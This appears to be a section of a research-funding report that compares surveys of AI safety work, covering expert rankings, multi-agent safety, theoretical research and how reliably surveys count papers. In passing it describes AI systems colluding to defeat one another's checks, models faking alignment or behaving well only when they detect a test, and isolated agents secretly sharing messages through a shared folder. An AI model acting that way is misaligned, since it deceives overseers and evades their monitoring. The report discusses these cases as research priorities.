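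| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44 | Controlling access to a model's internal parameters | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45 | AI built so that its safety can be verified | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

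Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring, and every area on interactions among AI systems ranked in the top 30. Theories of why deep learning works ranked at the bottom. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year window puts slow research at a disadvantage, but this can't fully explain the low scores for theory, because the raters also rated several theory areas low on importance.

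One different rating could change the order at the top. All three people who rated the importance of forecasting new abilities gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. If one had given it a 3, it would have come sixth. About half of the 76 ranked areas had five or fewer importance ratings. Averages of so few ratings are often extreme by chance, which may be why four of the top five areas and all of the bottom three had only three or four importance ratings.

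The broad preference for evaluation over deep-learning theory is more reliable, since no single rating could close a 16-point gap. But respondents rated whole categories at a time, so the same three people may have given all the low ratings for theory. The survey was also anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own research areas.

An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Ratings varied most for verifiable AI, with a combined variance of 2.80, so some of its 12 raters must have been very enthusiastic and others very sceptical. The 16 people who rated the search for hidden abilities mostly agreed, with a variance of 0.29. If the raters were a random sample, the margin of error for average importance would be about 0.9 points for verifiable AI and 0.3 for hidden abilities. A funder might still prefer verifiable AI after hearing the enthusiasts' reasons,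 which the score does not include.

Multiplying the averages also assumes that importance and tractability can make up for each other. Access control had one of the highest importance ratings but came 44th because the raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government that can spend far more should give that doubt less weight. O'Brien and colleagues separately list access control among the areas that may need larger and longer programmes.

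Another 29 areas have no score because fewer than three people rated them on importance or tractability. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and safety in systems other than language models. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research also have no score. A reader who looks only at the ranking could easily mistake these omissions for low scores.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask how much work each area already receives, so a high score doesn't establish a shortfall. They conclude that dangerous-capability evaluations have too little funding for their importance, but their direct evidence is thin. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured the top areas on dangerous capabilities wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. Evaluations were also among the best-staffed areas in the Shallow reviewers' estimates for 2025. The area may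 well need more people, but the scores can't show how many.

### Agendas drafted by large groups

Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors drafted the 2026 Singapore list by combining proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, with proposals from other recent lists of priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending the conference, then revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep the points on which contributors broadly agreed.

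The resulting list covers risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and society's resilience to failures and misuse. Resilience became a separate heading in 2026 because incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. The list also gives special weight to misuse, to openly released models almost as capable as the best closed ones, and to AI systems that undermine human oversight.

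Casper and Mindermann's summary for policymakers names priorities in seven areas. For cyber misuse alone, the priorities are better models of how attackers might use AI, harder tests, tools that favour defenders, faster repair of vulnerabilities, monitoring of groups of agents, stress tests of openly released models, and shared incident reports. Casper and Mindermann don't rank the priorities or estimate their cost, and they acknowledge that the contributors disagree about how to prioritise the research.

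The drafting process probably explains why documents like this rarely list work to drop. A contributor whose field is missing has a reason to ask for a paragraph, and the others have little reason to refuse because the document doesn't allocate money. Removing a field would mean telling a colleague, or another country's delegation, that its work isn't needed. The Singapore Consensus does exclude policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars, but it presents this as a limit on its scope, which doesn't imply that those subjects are unimportant. Because it was built from points of broad agreement, it may also leave out important topics on which contributors disagreed.

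The Singapore list can still strengthen a claim about a gap. Loss of control is one of its seven areas, and very few of the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted deal with risks of this kind. The list's contributors work for competing companies and governments, so their agreement is some evidence that loss of control needs research, but it doesn't show how much research would be enough.

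Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, used a more systematic procedure. They took the stages of risk management from existing international standards: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. For each stage they reviewed the literature, listed unsolved problems, named the people best placed to work on them, and sorted the problems into three types:

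- **Lack of consensus:** researchers don't agree on the science or the technique. One example is how to steer an AI system's behaviour well enough to reduce risk meaningfully, which they assign to alignment researchers and AI developers.
- **Conflict with established risk management:** AI doesn't fit the methods that other industries use. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs, for example, have to keep up with its changing abilities and uses.
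- **Poor implementation:** people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. Reports of serious AI incidents, for example, often don't lead to any corrective action. This problem goes to regulators, standards bodies and incident databases as well as developers.

This classification is more useful to a funder than a plain list of topics because it separates problems that need new science from those that need better practice. But the team doesn't say which problems matter most, and warns that its list isn't exhaustive.

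Ziosi and colleagues also explain that a stage with few listed problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to identify what is wrong, because many problems become visible only after researchers have made substantial progress. A funder who measured need by counting open problems would therefore send more money to the areas that researchers had already explored.

At least five people, including Casper and Plueckebaum, worked on both the Singapore and Oxford documents, so a topic that appears in both doesn't necessarily have the support of two separate groups.

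### From a neglected area to a grant

Even a well-supported gap doesn't settle where a funder should give. The argument for funding neglected work depends on four claims:

1. The area really does receive few resources.
2. Progress there would reduce the risk from AI, and extra money would buy more of it than in a crowded area.
3. The neglected methods fail under different conditions from the popular ones, so they would still protect people when the popular ones fail.
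4. Nobody else is about to fund the area.

The evidence for the first claim comes from the counts of papers, people and money, which are incomplete. The second claim is plausible because the first researchers in an area can choose the most promising problems. But some areas need a large investment before they produce anything, and the survey respondents apparently thought access control was one of them. Other areas may have few researchers because earlier researchers tried the obvious ideas and they didn't work.

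The third claim has been examined most carefully. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) begins with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent and any one technique is enough to prevent a disaster, all ten fail only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as with a single technique.

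The same reasoning can favour a less reliable method. Suppose a company already uses a technique that fails 10 per cent of the time. Adding a second technique that also fails 10 per cent of the time, but fails in half of the cases where the first does, would leave a 5 per cent chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons would leave a 3 per cent chance.

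Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned from early in training. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: human feedback, feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions, so combining them would give much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses.

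Other techniques differ more in their weaknesses. Dung and Mai argue that Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, would avoid several weaknesses of the usual methods, including early deception. They also find that debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, largely compensate for each other's weaknesses. However, all seven techniques except Scientist AI are vulnerable to a model generalising dangerously from its safety training.

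These results support funding methods with different weaknesses, whether or not those methods are neglected. A new variation on human feedback could have only two people working on it and still fail whenever the popular version does. A method also has to be usable, and Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to adopt it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue it, but it would do little to protect people from the systems companies deploy unless it also supervised those systems.

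The comparison is also exploratory, because Dung and Mai judged the techniques' weaknesses by argument, without testing the techniques together. Their judgements aren't always consistent. One example is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and a stronger system learns from the combined result. Their summary table marks it as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Their argument for seeking techniques with different weaknesses is sound, but these classifications aren't reliable enough for choosing between two specific grants.

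The fourth claim can fail because funders respond to the same information. If several of them read that an area is empty and can't see one another's plans, they may all fund it in the same year. Public grant lists can be months out of date, so a funder would need to ask the others directly about their plans.

A count also can't show why an area is empty. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that researchers may lack money, specialists or access to advanced AI systems, or that funders may not know the gap exists. Capable people may also have looked at the problem and decided it was hopeless. A grant can fix a lack of money, but researchers without access to these systems may need an agreement with AI companies first.

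## What the surveys found on multi-agent safety

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on multi-agent safety, but the specialists who answered the survey by O'Brien and colleagues rated it highly. The Shallow Review gave it its own heading in 2025.

| Source | What it covers | Result for multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 0 of 80 safety papers |
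| O'Brien and colleagues | Expert ratings, December 2024 to March 2025 | All six areas in the top 18 of 76 |
| Shallow review, 2025 | Research agendas, year to 30 November 2025 | Six agendas with 62 listed outputs |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers at ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 | 19 of 2,182 safety papers |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The experts rated how important the research is, while the other three results measure how much of it exists, each based on a different definition.

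Delaney and colleagues describe three kinds of harm that can arise between AI systems. Systems may fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars collide. They may collude against people's interests, as simple programs for setting fuel prices already appear to have done. Or their interactions may produce an outcome nobody intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in ways that were hard to predict, which helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

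Collusion also threatens other safety methods. In debate and in some control methods, one AI system checks the work of another, and the check fails if the two cooperate to hide something. Theories about cooperation between people may not help much here, because AI systems differ from people in important ways. For example, an AI agent may have to deal with many exact copies of itself.

### Why the company count was zero

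Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their figure understates the companies' work and cite five relevant papers with DeepMind authors. Two are about Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing tendencies such as cooperation in groups of AI agents. The first Melting Pot paper came out in 2021, before the period they studied, so no search method would have included it. The second came out during the period, but its title, "Melting Pot 2.0", contains none of the search terms, and DeepMind's website apparently didn't link to it.

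Two more papers, from 2023, are about norms and cooperation among agents. DeepMind employees contributed to both, but the first authors probably worked elsewhere. The remaining paper, from 2022, describes research by DeepMind's Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, which doesn't present its work as safety research.

Better search terms would have solved only part of the problem. Adding "multi-agent" would have found the 2022 paper, which has the term in its title, but not "Melting Pot 2.0". It would also have matched one of the 2023 papers, a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning, but the first-author rule would probably still have excluded that paper.

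A fair count would therefore have considered four of the five papers. Whether all four should be included depends on how closely a paper must be tied to large-scale risks. Melting Pot 2.0 is the strongest candidate, because developers could use it to measure how their agents treat one another. The 2022 paper is the weakest, because the team's aims go well beyond safety. Adding only Melting Pot 2.0 would give multi-agent safety about 1 per cent of the papers, the same as model organisms. Adding all four would give it 5 per cent, just ahead of honesty and power-seeking, which have three papers each.

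These four are only examples, so a full search might find more. It would also have to include the papers missing from other areas, such as the interpretability papers Arthur Conmy listed.

Even if the count of zero is correct, it is weak evidence that companies neglect multi-agent safety more than other researchers do, because 80 papers is a small sample for such a rare topic. In the conference study by Silva and Oduro, 0.9 per cent of the safety papers are about multi-agent safety. At that rate, the companies' 80 papers would include 0.7 on the topic on average, and there would be about an even chance of finding none.

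Readers could easily overlook these problems, because Delaney and colleagues explain only in the body of the report what the search missed. Their summary table gives the figure as 0 per cent, with a short footnote about DeepMind's papers on multi-agent interactions in general.

### The 19 conference papers

Silva and Oduro have a category for multi-agent safety, which they group with research on supervising systems that are hard for people to judge. It contains 19 papers over six years. They found 40 times as many papers on interpretability.

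Their rules could also exclude work like Melting Pot. A study of how small learning agents come to cooperate in a simulated game would probably count as general machine learning, because it doesn't deal with highly capable systems. None of the ten conferences specialises in multi-agent systems, although some conferences do.

Giving each paper one main topic lowers the figure further. A paper showing that a malicious instruction can spread from one agent to the next could reasonably count as red-teaming, which has 422 papers. Silva and Oduro let the language model record a second topic for each paper, but their published totals use only the first. When they checked the labels with another model, the two models chose the same broad group of topics for 85 per cent of the papers. At that level of agreement, a category of 19 papers could easily be off by several. The errors would have to be far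 larger for multi-agent safety to be a major topic at these conferences.

### How specialists rated the area

O'Brien and colleagues divided multi-agent interactions into six areas, and four to seven people rated each one. A separate category, cooperative AI, covered research on getting agents and people to work together well. It included mechanism design, or setting rules so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce a good result for the group.

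| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-agent interactions* | | | |
| Measuring how agents treat one another | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 |
| Security of groups of agents | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 |
| Safety and unexpected group abilities | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 |
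| Network effects and instability | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 |
| *Cooperative AI and mechanism design* | | | |
| Incentives for agents to cooperate | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 |
| Collaboration between people and AI | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Mechanism design and agent communication | 64 | 2.80 | 3.50 |

The six high ranks are weaker evidence than they seem, because mostly the same people must have produced them, and some of these people probably work on multi-agent safety. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of the top multi-agent area had chosen 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from 7th to 14th. Still, the raters agreed closely, and ratings for the security of groups of agents varied less than those for almost any other area.

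The low ratings for cooperative AI are harder to explain, because both categories include research on how agents communicate and how to make them cooperate. The ratings differ mainly in importance, which averages 4.4 for the areas under multi-agent interactions and 3.0 for those under cooperative AI. This may be because the survey asked about preventing severe harm, and it described multi-agent interactions in terms of malicious behaviour and cooperative AI in terms of beneficial cooperation. The two groups of raters may also have differed. Either way, the results support research on how groups of agents go wrong much more strongly than they support multi-agent research as a whole.

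The survey isn't fully independent of the company count, because the same institute published both, and both teams drew on a 2024 review of open problems by Usman Anwar and colleagues when they chose their categories. The survey's ratings came from outside specialists, so they still add evidence that the topic matters. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay within two years for multi-agent testbeds, which are controlled settings for studying agents together.

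### Six agendas, two of them about interacting AI systems

The heading "Multi-agent first" in the 2025 Shallow review covers a wide range of work.

| Agenda | Subject | Outputs | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory of how AI agents behave together | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Designing and testing groups of AI agents | 12 | 10–15 |
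| Aligning what? | Institutions, economies and other systems that include AI | 13 | 5–10 |
| Aligned to who? | The differing values of human communities | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning to context | AI that fits a role in human practices | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Rules drawn from idealised civic debate | 8 | 5–10 |
| Total | | 62 | 40–65 |

The two agendas on interacting AI systems, one on theory and one on tools, together have 24 outputs and 20 to 25 FTE. Using the total for the whole heading would make the area look two to three times as large.

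The estimate of 20 to 25 FTE may be too high because at least five researchers, including Lewis Hammond and Vincent Conitzer, appear under both agendas. If everyone who works on the theory also works on the tools, and the reviewers counted their full time twice, the figure would be 10 to 15 FTE. A broader count that added "Aligning what?", which includes economic systems made up of AI agents, would give 37 outputs and 25 to 35 FTE.

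Some relevant work also appears under other headings, such as control and debate, where researchers often have to consider whether two AI systems might collude, but the review doesn't count this work separately. Excluding that work, the theory and tools agendas account for about 3 per cent of the review's listed outputs and between 1 and 2 per cent of its estimated staff. These shares are close to the 0.9 per cent of conference papers, although the reviewers chose their material very differently.

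By comparison, sparse coding, a single interpretability technique, has 44 outputs and an estimated 50 to 100 FTE, two to five times as many people as work on interacting AI systems. However, sparse coding is one of the largest agendas in the review. Multi-agent safety is small but not among the smallest areas, since ten agendas have an estimated 1 to 10 FTE.

### Why companies might leave the work to others

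Delaney and colleagues say companies show little interest in multi-agent safety mainly because blame is hard to assign. For example, if a shopping agent from one company and a pricing agent from another settle into a pattern that cheats customers, each developer can say that its own agent behaved normally until it interacted with the other. Lawmakers may struggle to write a rule that holds the right company responsible.

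Competitors would also have to work together. Two companies may need to test their agents against each other to find out whether they interact safely, which takes time and could reveal trade secrets. They might also worry about breaking competition law. Delaney and colleagues think these obstacles can be overcome, since the law often allows companies to cooperate for the public good, for example on technical standards. Several leading developers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to help them cooperate on safety.

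Companies have one strong reason to study how agents interact, because customers will want agents that work well with others. But this encourages only part of the research. A company gains from an agent that negotiates well for its own customers, and much less from checking whether its agents collude at everyone else's expense.

In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research relevant to multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues see this as a sign that the companies are more interested in the subject than their publication record suggests. The sign is fairly weak, because sitting on a board takes little of a company's time, and a leader might support outside research because the company doesn't plan to do it. The Shallow review offers somewhat better evidence, since it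 lists DeepMind as a funder of both the theory and the tools agendas.

Researchers outside the companies have studied interacting agents for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues' examples of relevant work include a 2015 survey of how learning agents adapt to one another and a 2020 paper on collusion between pricing algorithms. Economists published the second in the *American Economic Review*, so a count of company papers or AI conference papers would not include it.

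This literature makes it less likely that researchers lack basic ideas about collusion or cooperation. But much of it concerns simple programs that choose from a fixed set of options, such as prices. An agent built on a language model can write messages, use software and change its plans. O'Brien and colleagues say more work is needed to apply what researchers know about simpler learning agents to these systems.

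### Growing need in 2025 and 2026

The counts of papers and staff give little information about 2026, when companies and their customers were using agents far more widely. In the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, Casper and Mindermann report that releases of AI agents accelerated sharply in 2025 and the agents became more autonomous. The research priorities in the Consensus include attacking groups of agents in tests to find their weaknesses, and monitoring them after release to catch coordinated misuse.

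A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is multi-agent stability. Casper and Mindermann say that some of the principles are well established and easier to put into practice, but those for multi-agent systems are still being researched. This suggests that developers don't yet have reliable methods to adopt for these systems, whereas child protection falls short even though the science is fairly mature.

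Another of the priorities, giving agents identities that others can verify, could make it easier to assign blame, because investigators could trace a harmful action to a particular agent and its operator. That wouldn't always settle who was at fault, since two agents can cause harm together while each follows its instructions. But companies would find it harder to avoid responsibility by claiming that nobody knows which agent did what.

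Developers may need to test agents in groups. Suppose a company runs many agents that it believes are isolated from one another, and some of them find a shared folder where they can leave messages. Someone who tested one agent alone could not see the agents share information or recruit one another. Such a failure would show a need for research on groups of agents, but it wouldn't show that researchers had neglected the subject, because serious failures can also happen in well-studied areas.

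### The gap that remains

Some research on multi-agent safety exists, but it seems to make up a small share of AI safety work, since the share is small in both the conference papers and the staff estimates. It is less certain that the area has too few researchers, because nobody has estimated how many it needs. The expert ratings and the rapid spread of AI agents make a shortage likely, but they don't show how large it is.

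The case for outside funding is strongest for interactions between agents from different developers, where all the obstacles to company research apply. A company has much clearer reasons to study groups of its own agents, because it can't share the blame with another developer and doesn't need a competitor's help, although it may not publish what it learns.

Funders have started to respond. The joint call for multi-agent research in 2026 offered up to $10 million, about the amount O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to imagine when rating tractability. Research from those grants may take a year or more to appear, so a count of papers from 2026 would probably miss most of it. Before funding more work based on the older counts, a funder should ask what the new grants cover, especially whether any pay for tests between different companies' agents.

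## What the surveys found on conceptual and theoretical work

Most surveys also find little conceptual work, but they define it differently. Headings such as "theory" and "safety by design" combine philosophy, mathematics about agents, and attempts to prove that a particular system is safe. These areas have different funders and critics, so a gap in one doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the others.

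### Philosophy, theory of agents and formal guarantees

Philosophical clarification is the work of determining what a notion means or whether an argument holds. For example, a 2024 paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann examined whether older philosophical arguments that AI systems would seek power apply to deep learning. Delaney and colleagues cite it as research on power-seeking tendencies, which they keep separate from safety by design. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes "philosophical clarity" in its definition of agent foundations, which it lists under "Theory". O'Brien and colleagues have no general category for such work, but they list some philosophical questions about values, including how to justify the values developers choose for an AI.

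In the mathematical theory of agents, researchers define agents precisely and try to prove things about them. Simple models treat the agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player looking at a board. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and it has limited computing power for reasoning about itself. Researchers in embedded agency look for models that still work under these conditions. Other theorists study incentives. In a 2022 paper, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to design agents that respect certain constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible. Delaney and colleagues cite this paper under agent foundations, which they treat as part of safety by design. O'Brien and colleagues cite it under "causal incentives", in a category that covers both theoretical foundations and provable safety.

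Formal guarantees concern systems that people intend to build and use. In guaranteed safe AI, the approach behind davidad's plan, researchers use a model of the world to prove that the risk of breaking a formal safety specification stays below a set threshold. The Shallow review describes two uses. An AI that isn't fully trusted could write code that comes with such a guarantee, or a "gatekeeper" program could stand between users and a dangerous system and allow only actions it can show to be safe. Nora Ammann, who works on this approach, notes that the specification needn't describe everything people value, because it could just mark some states of the world as unsafe.

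The surveys disagree most about where to put these guarantees. Delaney and colleagues group them with agent foundations, and *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* lists formal verification and agent foundations under one heading. The Shallow review puts guaranteed safe AI under "Safety by construction", which is separate from "Theory". Casper and Mindermann treat specification and verification as stages in developing a system, each with its own heading.

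Even the Shallow reviewers' division is imperfect. Their "Theory" heading includes attempts to prove that a safety process will meet a specification given enough data, training time and computing power, which is a kind of guarantee. They list assistance games under black-box safety, although these are mathematical models in which an AI is uncertain what a person wants and has to learn it.

### What the two company papers cover

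Delaney and colleagues classed only two of their 80 company papers as safety by design. One is the paper on discovering agents, which they moved there from interpretability. They mention a paper by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt as recent work in the area, and it may be the other. If so, both papers are mathematical theory of agents, and the count would include no company papers on formal guarantees or on whole brain emulation (building an AI closely modelled on the human brain), which Delaney and colleagues also include in safety by design.

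The count of two probably misses some theoretical work in other categories. Delaney and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramár under power-seeking, which shows that a tendency to seek power could survive the way training selects AI systems. The Shallow reviewers put formal models of power-seeking under "Theory". If all three power-seeking papers in the company count were theoretical, the total would be five of 80, or 6 per cent. That is two and a half times the published figure but still a small share.

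The low count also means different things for different parts of the category. Delaney and colleagues point out that guaranteed safe AI will get a lot of attention even if companies ignore it, because ARIA, the British research agency, is putting £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. They mention no comparable funding for agent foundations. A funder who read only that "safety by design" was neglected could easily give more money to the part that already had the most.

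### What a range of 14 to 73 people can show

The 2025 Shallow review has nine agendas under "Theory".

| Agenda | Aim | Outputs | Estimated FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Clarify and formalise notions such as agency and optimisation | 10 | None given |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and when these can be translated | 10 | 1–10 |
| Behavior alignment theory | Predict traits of future AI, such as power-seeking, with formal models | 10 | 1–10 |
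| Other corrigibility | Find the obstacles to AI that reliably accepts correction | 9 | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer an AI's goals whatever kind of computation it runs on | 7 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers people and AI | 6 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict when an unfamiliar input will cause extreme behaviour | 5 | 1–10 |
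| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety process works if it has enough resources | 4 | 5–10 |
| Tiling agents | Stop an aligned AI from changing itself into an unaligned one | 4 | 1–10 |
| Total | | 65 | 14–73 |

The upper figure is about five times the lower one. The reviewers estimate that 100 to 200 FTE work on reverse engineering, a single branch of interpretability. If their ranges are right, that branch still has more people than the eight theory agendas with estimates combined.

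The range is far too wide to show a trend. At the 21 per cent annual growth that Stephen McAleese estimated for the technical field, the number of theorists would take almost nine years to grow from the bottom of the range to the top. A funder also can't learn much from the range about what a grant would change, because hiring ten more theorists would increase the lower total by 71 per cent and the upper one by only 14 per cent.

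The true figure is probably closer to the low end of the range. If each of the six agendas estimated at 1 to 10 people had two, as Alex Altair's group did in 2024, the total would be 20 to 25. Agent foundations would add to this, since its entry names at least eight people. But some of them are also listed under other agendas, such as Abram Demski under tiling agents and Sam Eisenstat under natural abstractions.

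Theory accounts for about 8 per cent of the outputs listed in the review, but only 1 to 3 per cent of the staff it estimates. The eight theory agendas with staff estimates have 55 outputs, or at least 0.75 per full-time equivalent (FTE). The other agendas with staff estimates have at most 0.56 per FTE, based on the low end of their staff ranges.

One person can write a forum post about a definition or a partial proof without running an experiment, while an empirical paper may need a team of engineers and a lot of computing power. A few theorists who post often can therefore make their area look well covered, even if they get no more done than empirical researchers.

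### How publication habits hide conceptual work

The Shallow reviewers collected every post on the Alignment Forum, where some theorists publish. A survey of peer-reviewed papers will find much less of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's keyword search, for example, could miss a paper on embedded agency that discusses agents, environments and self-reference without using any of their safety terms.

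They also dropped papers that didn't give a need for safe AI as a motivation. That is a reasonable way to exclude general machine learning, but it could also exclude a decision theory result that a philosopher published for its own sake and safety researchers later used. Some theory was still included, and the influential papers they list under "undesirable behavior" include one on the corrigibility of rational agents and one on agents that can modify their own code.

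The names of the agendas cause more trouble, because a searcher would need to know already about "tiling agents" or "high-actuation spaces" to look for them. Formal verification, by contrast, is an established term in computer science. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found a large cluster of papers on safe reinforcement learning, with mathematical work on stability, convergence and keeping a system within set limits. A keyword search will therefore tend to make theory look like mostly control engineering and miss much of the work on what an agent is.

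Some conceptual work leaves almost no public record. Altair was already calling his group Dovetail Research in 2024, but he hadn't yet published the name. He described its output that year as mostly exposition. Researchers who share drafts in private documents are even harder to find, and even the Shallow Review misses them.

Forum-based surveys can miss academic theory, because a university researcher who proves a useful theorem about verification may never post on the Alignment Forum. The Shallow review probably understates theory written for academic journals. Conference counts, in turn, probably understate theory written for the forums. Adding the two counts would help only if the surveyors first agreed on which mathematics counts as safety research.

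### The case for more theory

Supporters of theoretical work point to the limits of testing. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers now judge a deep learning system safe mainly because they have looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. A limited set of tests can't cover every situation the system will meet after release. The evidence would be even weaker if an advanced system behaved well only when it detected a test. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen cars, which produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road.

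Agent foundations is meant to help where trial and error would be too dangerous. If researchers understood precisely what makes a system pursue a goal, they might be able to design one that behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations. Guaranteed safe AI seeks similar confidence through proof. Neither has yet produced a method for making today's most capable models safe, so the case for both rests on what the research might achieve.

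Theory might also remain useful if AI technology changes. Researchers working on high-actuation spaces argue that current interpretability tools assume a particular kind of computation and may fail on systems built differently. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, doubts that plain foundation models (large models trained on broad data) will transform the world. She thinks that if they do, it will be because they are implicitly doing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn rewards. In either case, a theory of agents that learn from rewards could still apply. This is a good reason to include some theory in a varied set of safety projects, but it doesn't determine how much to include.

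Companies are unlikely to pay for much conceptual and theoretical work, because it offers little benefit to their current products. Delaney and colleagues add that funders should often back research that is likely to fail, provided that success would have an unusually large effect. This argument favours theory only if its chance of success isn't too small, and critics of theoretical work think it is.

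### The case that the field is rightly small

The strongest doubts about agent foundations came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long one of its main supporters. MIRI had moved away from this research by 2024 and, according to Delaney and colleagues, had become increasingly pessimistic that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI knew the research well and had no obvious reason to play down its own results, so its judgement deserves considerable weight. But that judgement is about how quickly the research would produce results, and it doesn't imply that testing will be enough.

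How much time remains is uncertain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* records forecasts from the leaders of three AI companies for when AI will fully automate AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035. A ten-year mathematical programme makes little sense if the earliest date is right. AI systems that can do research might also speed up theoretical work, but people would still have to judge whether a proof used the right definition of safety.

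Adam Gleave said he wasn't convinced that the ambitious versions of guaranteed safe AI were tractable. He thought the more manageable work, such as a preprint on using Bayesian probability to make AI predictions safer, was neat but avoided the hard parts. Delaney and colleagues also warn that demonstrably safe systems may at first be simpler and less capable than others, which would make companies reluctant to switch to them.

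The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues preferred practical evaluation to theory, but their ratings varied a great deal between kinds of theory.

| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical foundations for evaluation | 24 | 4.07 (15) | 3.81 (16) |
| Justifying the choice of values | 37 | 4.00 (4) | 3.50 (4) |
| AI built so that its safety can be verified | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) |
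| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) |
| Causal incentives | 71 | 2.90 (10) | 2.90 (10) |
| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) |

Theories of how deep learning works ranked in the bottom three places, but they are a separate subject from agents and formal guarantees. Decision theory, embedded agency and formal verification ranked in the middle or lower middle. Their importance ratings were all above the neutral point of 3, and their tractability ratings were only just above it. On average, the raters leaned towards thinking that solutions would matter, but weren't confident that about $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. MIRI left agent foundations for a similar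 reason.

The middling scores for agent theory and formal guarantees are worse than they look, because many of the people who rated these areas probably work on something related and might be expected to favor them. The high rank for theory of evaluation, which had more raters than any other area in the table, shows that respondents didn't object to theory in general.

### What the dispute depends on

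Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment will be. The Shallow Review labels six of the nine theory agendas as meant for the worst case and the other three for a pessimistic one. People who expect the usual training methods to work therefore have little reason to want more theorists, but those who expect them to fail on very capable systems may think that a few dozen is far too few. They might also consider control and reverse engineering, which the review also labels as worst-case work and which can be tested on current models.

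The case for more money also differs between the kinds of work. The ARIA programme funds formal guarantees, and the theory of agents also receives some public money. The Shallow Review lists ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute as funders of the learning-theoretic agenda. It also lists the institute, which runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, as a funder of asymptotic guarantees. Kosoy has also received support for her work on guaranteed safe AI. Some money intended for guarantees may therefore pay for more basic theory, which makes the two budgets hard to separate.

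Other conceptual work receives much less funding. Grants in the corrigibility fund's first round averaged $16,500, which wouldn't support most researchers for a year. Some of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but the fund had so little money that it probably had to turn down good ones too. For corrigibility, at least, a funder could easily check whether money is the main obstacle by reading the rejected applications.

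## Testing whether a reported gap is real

A low count may mean that few people work on a problem, or only that the surveyor missed their papers or put them in another category. The search is the first thing to check, because later steps can't recover papers it didn't find.

### Coverage

The simplest test is to see whether the search finds papers already known to belong. The surveyor collects these papers some other way, for example from researchers' own publication lists, and calculates what share of them the search returned. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* calls this share relative recall and uses it to test three sets of search terms for finding clinical trials in MEDLINE, a medical database. The known papers were 1,456 trials that earlier reviews had included, and the three searches found 98, 94 and 91 per cent of them.

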